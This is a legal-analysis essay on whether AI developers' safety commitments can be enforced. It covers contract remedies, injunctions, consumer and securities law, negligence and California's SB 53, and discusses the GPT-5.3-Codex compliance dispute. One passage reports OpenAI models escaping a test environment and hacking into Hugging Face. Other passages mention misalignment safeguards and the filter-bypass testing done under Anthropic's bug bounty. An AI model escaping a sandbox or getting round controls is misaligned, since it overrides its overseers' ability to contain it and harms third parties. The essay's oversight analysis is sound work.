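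People who chose their careers because of the promise might try promissory estoppel. In *Toscano v Greene Music* (2004), a California court allowed a man who had resigned because of a false promise of a new job to claim the wages he would have earned in his old one. Someone who turned down a better-paid job to join Anthropic could point to a similar loss. But Toscano never got the new job, whereas an Anthropic recruit did and lost only the policy. Anthropic could also point out that its policy was expressly open to revision. Private assurances that the company was bound by the policy would help the recruit's case if they came from someone with the authority to give them. A judge would ask who had promised what and who had relied on it, and Karnofsky said he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of this.

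### A pause without a promise

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused anyway. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company's newly listed shares rose about 7% when the market opened. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

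This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. Anthropic says in its current policy that it "would strongly consider" pausing even when none of its commitments require it. But six weeks is a short delay, and investors evidently didn't mind it. The old promise was meant for a pause that might last much longer and cost much more.

The announcement doesn't give outsiders any right to the delay either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. He also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, though it sounds much bigger than a six-week delay.

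### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for a kind of risk if another developer releases a system that poses a high risk of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

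These conditions substantially limit OpenAI's discretion under the clause. An outsider could check whether the company had announced a reduction, and might be able to compare the two companies' safeguards. A court would have little reason to call the rest of the framework illusory because of this clause.

The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's may not achieve much. Suppose a careless company releases a dangerous model with safeguards that stop 20% of attempts to misuse it, while OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 30% and still meet the condition. The judgment about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself. The more harm the careless company's model can already do, the easier it is to argue that OpenAI's model would add little.

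OpenAI can also change the framework without using the clause, as Anthropic did with its own policy. Version 2.2 of that policy had an exception that would have required Anthropic, if it used the exception, to acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation. Anthropic never announced that the exception applied, and instead rewrote the policy under its general power to make changes. It kept a weaker form of the same duties. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because competitors' models are just as risky, its Risk Report must explain the comparison and its own efforts to encourage regulation, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

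### Reading the change clause

A reader therefore needs to know what the clause on changes says, especially about who can approve them, before relying on anything else in a framework. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board doesn't need the Trust's consent, so the Trust can't veto a new version under this clause. The power to interpret the policy matters too. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would resolve unintended ambiguities according to the judgment of either of those two executives, so either could change what a vague promise meant in practice without changing its text.

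Commitments also differ in how much notice the developer must give before changing them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to publish a new version "before any changes take effect". Since version 3.0, Anthropic has only had to publish it "prior to or on its effective date", so a promise can end on the same day readers learn of the change. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but not in advance. Ninety days' notice would at least give customers time to renegotiate and employees time to object.

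Whether a change applies to models already in training also matters, because that is when a developer is most tempted to relax its rules. It has already spent money on the model and may have seen worrying test results. Under the first version of the policy, if a model triggered a warning test and Anthropic concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. That is sensible if the test was too cautious, but Anthropic itself made that judgment. Version 3.0 has no rule that keeps the old terms in force for models already in training.

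A developer could limit its freedom to weaken the commitment by adding one sentence promising that each model will remain subject to the version in force when that model's training began, unless a later version is stricter. If it has also put up a bond, it would need to fix the commitment's terms for as long as the bond lasts, because otherwise it could avoid paying by changing the commitment.

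## Where the reasoning fails when the promise is not to pay money

Suppose a developer promises in its contract with a hospital to pause training if one of its models reaches a dangerous capability before adequate safeguards are ready. The promise is firm, the hospital has accepted it, and the developer has not changed it. A model then reaches that capability before the safeguards are ready, and the developer keeps training.

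The £100 judgment gave Mrs Carlill exactly what the smoke ball company had promised her. The judge in the hospital's case would have a much harder job, because a promise to pause differs from the company's promise in five ways: the sum at stake, whether paying money can fulfil the promise, who can tell when the duty falls due, who suffers the loss, and what a court can order.

### The price of a pause

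In the Court of Appeal, Lindley LJ pointed out that the company had made "an express promise to pay 100l. in certain events". Mrs Carlill was therefore claiming a debt, and someone who claims a debt doesn't have to prove a loss. The hospital would be claiming damages, so someone would have to calculate how much money would put it in the position it would have been in if the developer had kept its promise.

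Even the cost of a pause to the developer is hard to estimate. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, imagined Anthropic delaying its models under Appendix A and losing perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day. When Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November 2026, its shares closed 15.9% higher, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The two pauses aren't comparable, and investors may have been reacting to other news. Still, an expert witness would struggle to say whether a pause raises or lowers a company's value. In any case, damages depend on the hospital's loss, not the developer's savings.

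English courts have sometimes awarded the fee a claimant could have charged for releasing the other side from its promise. In *Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes* (1974), a builder put up houses that a covenant prohibited. The judge didn't want to order their demolition, so he awarded the landowner 5% of the builder's expected profit.

The UK Supreme Court limited this approach in *Morris-Garner v One Step* (2018). For an ordinary breach of contract, a claimant can now recover a release fee only if the breach deprived it of something like a valuable asset, such as a property right or control of confidential information. A right to have someone else leave their computers idle probably doesn't qualify.

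### What money in the bank can do

A. L. Smith LJ said that the company had lodged the £1000 "wherewith to satisfy any possible demands". If the company had paid Mrs Carlill from that deposit, it would have kept its promise.

Money can also be used to fulfill some promises indirectly. If a builder abandons a roof, the owner can hire another builder to finish it and send the first one the bill. Similarly, if a developer promises to commission an outside review, money in an account could be used to pay the reviewers, though they would still need access to the model. But the hospital can't hire another company to pause in the developer's place, because the developer would still be training the dangerous model.

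The first version of Anthropic's policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford to pause. A cash reserve does make pausing easier, but it also makes it easier to carry on, because it can pay for more computing power.

### Who can see the trigger

A doctor could examine Mrs Carlill for influenza, and the company had no say in the diagnosis. No laboratory could have tested her, though, because scientists didn't isolate the human virus until 1933.

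The smoke ball company chose to make its promise even though its customers could check the facts and it couldn't. With a safety framework, the developer has the evidence that the people relying on the promise lack.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic treats a model as highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" for automating AI research. On a literal reading, the trigger is the company's conclusion rather than the model's ability. Anthropic will also itself decide whether to extend the November delay.

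More measurable goals have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal with a target date of 1 January 2027. The company wanted an internal method at least as good at getting round its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. In October 2026 it announced that it had met the goal early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. Few safety goals are this specific, but Anthropic ran both sides of the comparison and assessed the result in its own report.

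A lawsuit would give the hospital access to internal documents and let its lawyers question the developer's staff. But the hospital would need a reason to suspect a breach before it sued, and the developer might have replaced the model twice by the time of the trial. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they might discover that the company had skipped a report, but not that it had misjudged a threshold.

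### Too little loss, then too much

Contract damages normally cover only the claimant's own loss. If the developer keeps training and nothing goes wrong, the hospital has probably lost nothing and would receive nominal damages, a token sum for the breach.

Even an extremely reckless breach of a safety commitment would usually entitle each person to little or nothing in damages. Suppose the breach creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people, which is 1,000 deaths on average. If we value each life at $10 million, as American regulators roughly do, the expected harm is $10 billion. Spread over eight billion people, that is $1.25 each, and courts don't generally award damages just for being exposed to a risk.

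If the pandemic happened, it would cause $100 trillion in harm, more than any company could pay. Many of the victims would be dead, and most survivors would have no contract with the developer. The hospital would still have to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm.

A court can occasionally take away the profit from a breach when the claimant has lost nothing. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2001), George Blake, a former British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, had published his memoirs after promising not to disclose official information. The House of Lords awarded the government the royalties his publisher still owed him, but said that the remedy was for exceptional cases. A government with its own contract for a pause might persuade a court that its case was exceptional too, but a hospital would find this harder. There may also be no profit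 to take from a model still in training.

Lawyers have argued for centuries about whether a promisor should be free to break a contract and pay damages instead. In *Co-Operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, a case about a supermarket, Lord Justice Millett traced the dispute back to Sir Edward Coke, who thought promisors should have that freedom, and Lord Ellesmere. He added that modern economic theory supports Coke. The theory works well when damages cover the harm, because the promisor then breaks its promise only if doing so is worth more than the harm it causes. But a developer that expects to pay only nominal damages can break its promise for almost nothing.

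### The singer, the storehouses and the supermarket

The hospital would therefore do better to ask the court to order the developer to keep its promise. English and American judges have discretion over whether to make such an order, and they are much more willing to forbid an act than to require one.

In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the opera singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London for three months and not to sing anywhere else without his permission. A rival theatre offered her more money. The Lord Chancellor, Lord St Leonards, said he couldn't make her sing for Lumley, but he barred her from singing for the rival, and she sang for neither of them that season.

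Lord Cairns stated the principle more broadly in *Doherty v Allman* (1878). If people agree with their eyes open that one of them will not do a particular thing, he said, a court only has to repeat the promise as an injunction. It needn't ask how much harm the breach would do, which would help a claimant who can't prove a loss. The tenant in that case wanted to turn some run-down Irish storehouses into homes, and the landlord lost because the tenant had never promised not to. The remark therefore wasn't strictly necessary to the decision, but English courts have followed it ever since.

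Courts can also act quickly. In *Araci v Fallon* (2011), a jockey had promised to ride one owner's horse in the Derby and not to ride a rival horse, but then arranged to ride one. The Court of Appeal stopped him just before the race.

The supermarket was a Safeway in Sheffield, by far the largest shop in its shopping centre. The tenant, Argyll, had promised in its 35-year lease to keep the shop open during the usual hours of business. The shop lost about £70,000 in a year, and Argyll closed it in May 1995. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to keep trading until the lease ended in 2014, unless it found someone to take over. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1997, leaving the landlord with damages.

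Lord Hoffmann gave several reasons in his opinion, which is printed in Estates Gazette's *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*:

- A court enforces its orders by punishing people for contempt, and managers who make every decision under that threat can't run a business sensibly.
- The parties might keep coming back to court for rulings on whether Argyll was obeying the order.
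- The lease didn't specify how much Argyll had to sell or how much of the floor it had to use, so it could have reopened with the cheapest shop that met the wording.
- Argyll stood to lose more by trading than the landlord would lose from the closure, so the landlord could have charged it an inflated price for its release.

He distinguished between ordering somebody to carry on an activity and ordering them to achieve a result. Courts sometimes order people to build or repair something, because a judge can look at the finished work and decide whether it is good enough. He also warned that a promise can be definite enough to support a claim for damages but too imprecise for a court to order somebody to perform it.

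The promise "We will apply adequate safeguards" has most of the same problems as the supermarket case. Attackers keep finding ways around a model's filters and the developer keeps changing the filters, so each change could start another argument about what was adequate. The developer would also have a reason to do the minimum. The LessWrong post predicted that Anthropic, under pressure during a pause, would "probably take the cheapest actions" to fix its model.

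"We will not release the model before the institute publishes its review" is much more like Wagner's promise, because the judge only has to find out whether the institute has published the review.

Even a promise worded as a prohibition can be too vague for a court to enforce. An injunction that repeated OpenAI's promise about "High" capability models would leave the judge to decide whether the company had "sufficiently" minimised the risk.

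A promise to stop training is also a promise not to do something, so a court might enforce it more readily than the supermarket case suggests. But it is hard to say when the pause begins and ends, and whether minor adjustments to an existing model count as training. If the text defined these by events outside the developer's control, an English judge could treat the promise much like the singer's.

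The table below applies this reasoning to five promises, assuming each is part of a binding contract. The 14-day wait comes from *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), which describes Anthropic's plan to delay using a new model for research aimed at improving later ones. Duball quoted the phrase "robust internal controls" from the Joint Commitment.

| Promise | What the judge would have to decide | Chance of an order |
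|---|---|---|
| Not to release a model before a named institute publishes its review | Whether the review has appeared | Good |
| To publish a risk report every six months | Whether a report has appeared | Fair, though the judge would probably not assess its quality |
| Not to use a new model for research on later models for 14 days | When the 14 days began, and what counts as such research | Fair if the text defines both |
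| To pause training until the developer is satisfied with its safeguards | Whether the developer is honestly satisfied | Poor |
| To maintain robust internal controls | What "robust" requires, perhaps many times over | Very poor |

### Getting the order in time

Even a claimant with a well-worded promise has to get to court before the release, because nobody can get back every copy of a model that people have downloaded. If the developer runs the model only on its own computers, a judge could still order it to withdraw the model afterwards.

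The claimant may also need a lot of money. A court that blocks a release before the trial will normally require the claimant to cover the developer's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrong. The hospital might be unwilling to take that risk even if it were confident that the developer had broken its promise.

California restricts these orders more strictly. Under section 3390 of its Civil Code, a court can't order someone to perform an agreement whose terms don't make the required act clear. Under section 3423, a court generally can't forbid the breach of a contract that it wouldn't order someone to perform, except for some personal services contracts. A California judge would therefore have less freedom than Lord St Leonards to pick out the one enforceable promise in a vague document. It would be safer to put the promise not to release the model in a separate agreement.

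Scottish courts are more willing to order a party to perform its promise. In *Highland and Universal Properties v Safeway Properties* (2000), the Court of Session refused to follow the House of Lords and held that a court could order a tenant to keep its shop open, according to Building Law Monthly's *Keep open covenant held to be enforceable in Scotland*. Lord Hoffmann had acknowledged that Scotland, France and Germany start from the position that a claimant is entitled to performance, though he expected judges everywhere to weigh similar practical concerns. The Scottish decision makes it hard to argue that courts are unable to supervise a business. A developer that wants others to be able to enforce its commitment could consider choosing Scots law.

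### Adding $10 million to the promise

Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Suppose it had copied the smoke ball company and added, "$10 million is deposited with our bank, showing our sincerity in the matter."

The new sentence would help to answer the objection that the promise was puffery, as the £1000 did in *Carlill*. It would do almost nothing about the five differences:

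- **The sum.** The text now includes a figure, but Anthropic hasn't promised to pay it to anyone.
- **The fit.** The money could pay for better safeguards, but it wouldn't stop the training.
- **The trigger.** Anthropic would still decide whether its safety procedures had kept up.
- **The loss.** The hospital would still have to prove its own loss, and even then it would have no special right to the deposit. If a catastrophe happened, $10 million would be far too little.
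- **The order.** The judge would have the same trouble deciding what to forbid and for how long.

The sentence wouldn't even be strong evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic could take the $10 million deposit back whenever it liked. The deposit was also small for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion, about 8,000 times as much, when it listed its shares in November 2026.

The developer could instead promise, "We will pay $10 million to the hospital if we continue training after the institute reports that our model has crossed the threshold." This is much closer to the smoke ball company's promise, because the sum is fixed, paying money fulfils it, and the institute decides whether the trigger has occurred. A judge would only have to order payment, and the hospital wouldn't need to prove a loss, provided the sum satisfies the penalty rule, under which courts refuse to enforce some excessive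 agreed payments.

But the hospital would be enforcing only the promise to pay, so a developer that valued the training at more than $10 million could pay and keep training instead of pausing.

### Promises that courts do enforce

Courts sometimes make people keep promises that benefit the public and don't involve paying money. In 1808 Charles Tulk sold the garden in the middle of Leicester Square in London to a buyer who promised to keep it in good order and free of buildings. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), the court stopped Moxhay, a later owner who knew about the promise, from building there.

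The promise in Tulk v Moxhay not to build on a garden is quite like a promise not to train a model. But Tulk still owned houses around the square, so he had an interest of his own to protect, and anyone walking past could see whether Moxhay was building. Later courts treated the decision as covering only the promise not to build, not the promise to look after the garden, which was derelict by the 1870s. The public also had no say in enforcing the promise, and in 1851 a mapmaker put up a giant globe in the garden after reaching an agreement with the Tulk family.

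Courts have also ordered people to build things. In *Wolverhampton Corporation v Emmons* (1901), a town council had cleared a site and sold part of it to Emmons, who promised to build houses there. When he didn't, the Court of Appeal ordered him to build them. Lord Justice Romer set three conditions for such an order. The contract must define the work clearly, damages must be inadequate, and the defendant must have possession of the land, so that the claimant can't get somebody else to do the work.

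A developer that breaks a promise to pause meets two of these conditions rather well, because damages are plainly inadequate and only the developer can stop its own training. The first condition is harder to meet, since Emmons had agreed to detailed plans for eight houses and most frameworks have nothing as precise. The council had also given Emmons land in return for his promise, much as standards bodies adopted Motorola's technology after it promised to license its patents.

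A government could put itself in the council's position by selling a developer land for a data centre in return for a promise not to release any model trained there until a named institute had published its review. If the developer tried to release one early, the government would have a contract, its own reason to sue and a promise that a judge could repeat almost word for word in an injunction.

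## When a broken commitment is unlawful without a contract

Most people who might be harmed by an unsafe AI model can't insist on a contract with its developer, as a government selling land can with a buyer. If they sue for breach of contract, they usually lose because they never accepted an offer or can't prove a loss. Some other laws require neither an accepted offer nor proof of loss. A developer can break consumer or securities law by misleading people about its safety practices, break a statute by ignoring its own framework, or break an agreement it made with a regulator. Often only a public official can sue, so enforcement depends on whether that official chooses to act.

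### Misleading consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that any particular customer read the statement, a requirement that was a problem for the airline passengers in *Dyer*.

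Soon after the White House announced the first joint pledge in July 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* that the FTC could enforce it. The companies' executives had affirmed the pledge in public, and some companies had repeated it on their websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against businesses that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring Europeans' personal data to America. The FTC also judges a statement by the "net impression" it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so a qualification deep inside a framework might not correct the impression left by a reassuring headline.

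Kelley Drye admitted that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, so judges have rarely tested these arguments. The firm expected the FTC to act on the pledges, but the main deception cases against AI developers have come from the states, which have almost identical powers.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. A developer that misdescribed its safety testing once would probably face years of supervision rather than a large fine.

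Materiality could also be a problem. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays may not care whether its developer tested its ability to help make biological weapons. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a developer could try to rebut the presumption. That would be harder if the developer had advertised its safety testing to hospitals and banks.

Developers often address their frameworks to politicians and journalists as much as to customers, and might argue that consumer law doesn't apply to such publications. Nike made a similar argument in California. In 1996 and 1997, after reports of bad conditions in its suppliers' factories, it defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. It said, among other things, that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a Californian who claimed no loss of his own, sued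 Nike for making false statements. Nike replied that the First Amendment protected its statements as part of a public debate.

The California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three in *Kasky v Nike* (2002). It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech because the company had made factual claims about its own business to an audience that included its customers. A state may punish commercial speech that is misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it without deciding it. Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

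A developer's claim that it tests models in an isolated environment is much like Nike's claim about wages, since both describe the company's own operations, unlike a prediction that AI will cure cancer. But Kasky couldn't bring the same suit today. Since 2004, private claimants under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, though the state's Attorney General doesn't have to.

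European Union law deals with broken pledges more directly. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers. The commitment must be verifiable, and firm rather than aspirational. The company must have told consumers that the code binds it, and the breach must be likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy.

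The Seoul promise to publish a framework by the summit in France easily meets the first two conditions. Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a signatory had done so. Outsiders can't easily verify the promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks, although it sounds firmer. Even the publication promise might fail the last condition, because few consumers choose a chatbot based on its developer's framework. The directive also defines a code as rules for "traders" who agree to follow them, and that definition fits a joint pledge better than a framework that one company wrote for itself.

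Since 27 September 2026, the EU has required companies that advertise their future environmental performance to publish a plan with measurable targets, deadlines and regular checks by an independent expert. It has no similar rule for developers that promise safer models.

### Promises never meant and promises later dropped

A developer that breaks a promise hasn't necessarily misled anyone, because it may have meant what it said and later changed its mind. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), by contrast, a company's directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve the company's buildings and expand its business, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen said that a man's state of mind is as much a fact "as the state of his digestion", so the directors had misstated a fact by misstating their intentions.

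California's Civil Code similarly treats a promise as fraudulent if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. But the California Supreme Court held in *Tenzer v Superscope* (1985) that breaking a promise isn't enough to prove that the person never intended to keep it. The claimant needs other evidence, such as private notes like Greg Brockman's about OpenAI's nonprofit status, or a contrary plan the company had already approved.

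Critics of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would find this hard to prove. Their best evidence might be that Anthropic repeated the promise in May 2025, three months after Holden Karnofsky started pushing for a new version. But an employee's argument for dropping a promise doesn't show that the company had already decided to drop it.

The way a company changes a promise can still be unlawful. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, had told customers that it wouldn't share their personal information without consent. It then rented the information to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged in 2004 that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was an unfair practice. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

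By the same reasoning, a developer that advertised a safeguard to sell a year's access would take a legal risk if it removed the safeguard halfway through the year. The risk would be much lower if it removed the safeguard only for new customers and told them so.

### Misleading investors

Investors can sue over false statements that affect the price of their shares, and companies often reply that the statements were puffery. American courts have accepted this defence for general statements about following the rules, but less readily when a company has described how its safety system works or how well it has performed.

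The health insurer Cigna published a code of ethics that stressed compliance with the law, and it told investors that it had established policies for complying with Medicare rules. In 2016 regulators stopped it from enrolling new customers in some of its Medicare plans because of serious failings, and its share price fell. In *Singh v Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York dismissed the investors' claim. It called the statements in the code "a textbook example" of puffery and thought the statements about Medicare policies were too tentative and generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

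BP made more specific claims about safety. After an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, it told investors about a new system for managing safety across its operations. Investors later alleged that the system didn't cover rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon, where 11 people died in April 2010. A federal judge in Texas let them pursue the claim that BP had misled them about which operations the system covered.

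Massey Energy had told investors that its miners lost less time to injuries than the industry average. In April 2010, an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and investors sued, alleging that Massey had understated its injuries. A federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey then settled for $265 million.

The BP and Massey rulings only allowed the claims to continue, so neither judge found that the company had committed fraud. The rulings are still useful guides to the wording of a safety framework. An investor would have little basis for a claim over "We take safety seriously", but might have one if a company falsely said it had tested a model for a dangerous ability.

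Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 exposes it to stricter rules. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company for a material misstatement in the registration statement for its shares without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Congress has given companies some protection for statements about the future, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

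In an amended registration statement of 10 November, Anthropic referred to "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". It warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed that week. Such a warning would help Anthropic if investors later accused it of hiding the danger. But it wouldn't excuse a false statement that the company was following its safety policy, because investors who know about the danger may still care whether the company is taking the precautions it describes.

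Securities law protects investors against losing money on their shares. If Anthropic secretly skipped a test, released the model and made a large profit, its shareholders would have no claim until the truth came out and the share price fell. Even then, they might struggle to sue as a group. In *Ludlow v BP* (2015), investors who had bought BP shares before the Deepwater Horizon spill said the company had hidden the true risk of a disaster. An appeals court refused to let them sue as a class because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the risk.

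### Negligence

People who suffer physical harm from an AI model could sue the developer for negligence without relying on any promise. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm. The developer's published safety framework could help them show a lack of reasonable care, because it describes what the developer thinks a careful company should do.

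California courts allow an organization's own safety rules as evidence in negligence cases. In *Dillenbeck v City of Los Angeles* (1968), a police car answering an emergency call collided with another car. The state's Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's safety rules about driving to emergencies. The rules helped to show what care the situation required, though they didn't settle whether the officer had been careless.

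The Indiana Supreme Court identified a drawback of this argument in *Wal-Mart v Wright* (2002). Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart, and the trial judge told the jury that it could treat the company's manual as evidence of what the company considered ordinary care. The Supreme Court said this was wrong because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and treating its rules as the legal minimum would discourage that.

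A jury could allow for this by comparing several developers' frameworks. If twelve companies promised to run a test and one skipped it, the promises would be fairly good evidence that a careful developer runs it, while a promise from only one company would be much weaker evidence. The developer could also defend itself by showing that it had followed its published framework and that experts considered the procedure sensible.

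### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes it a legal duty for some AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and prominently publish a framework for catastrophic risk.

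Where a law requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, breaking a commitment in the framework can be unlawful without a contract. Whether the developer has broken the commitment depends on how it is worded. If the framework says only that the developer aims to run a test, trying to run it may be enough to comply.

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer decides what to say about each, and must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the section doesn't set a standard for how good the justification must be. A developer could apparently start working under weaker rules several weeks before the public saw them.

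SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is complying with its framework. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a developer that broke its own framework because it had misread it. A judge might still consider an honest mistake when deciding how severe the breach was.

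Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General may sue for it. An earlier draft set the maximum penalty at $10 million and would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed both provisions in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

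An injured person might still be able to use a breach of SB 53 in a negligence suit. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that someone who broke a statute was negligent if the breach injured the kind of person the statute was meant to protect, in the kind of way it was meant to prevent. Somebody hurt in a catastrophe could argue that SB 53 exists to prevent such injuries. A developer would answer that the law is mainly about transparency and that the legislature let only the Attorney General enforce it.

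SB 53 also has a gap in its incident reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had no duty to report this to the state, because developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The next month, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

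### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The best-documented argument about compliance with SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new programming model. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level.

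The classification triggered several safeguard requirements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Nolan (2026) reported both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

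The disagreement comes from two neighbouring columns of the table, one listing safeguards and the other describing risks. Only the risk column mentions autonomy. There, OpenAI warns that models able to get round its controls could undermine its handling of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said in its system card that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant the autonomy condition to apply to the safeguard as well.

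The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. It calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which suggests that each one addresses a risk in the next column. If that risk arises only when a model is autonomous, requiring the safeguard for other models seems pointless.

The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. OpenAI limited the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use, and the misuse safeguards in the same list to external release. It evidently could have added a condition about autonomy too, but didn't. Elsewhere in the framework, in a row about long-range autonomy, OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model has High capability in any of the framework's main risk categories. It calls this only a "potential response", but doesn't make it depend on whether the model is autonomous.

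Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to judge that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and its experts' opinions. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but hadn't been equally cautious about autonomy. He thought OpenAI had broken the law, though he also worried that the law was punishing it for making good commitments and being honest about them.

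California would also have to prove that OpenAI had used the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI's developers had said they used early versions to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment, which suggests substantial use. The framework's table includes no threshold for large-scale use.

OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by changing the clause before it released the model and publishing its reason for the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. If the note in the system card changed the rule rather than clarifying it, OpenAI arguably also had to publish a modified framework.

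OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no court had ruled on the allegation by early December 2026.

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for three later releases: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. One of the four risks was loss of control over a model, which OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework doesn't assess separately.

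OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to the assessments it had published under the Preparedness Framework. A court could check for missing tiers much more easily than decide what "in conjunction with" meant. OpenAI might answer that it had promised to assign tiers, not to publish them, but SB 53 separately requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model.

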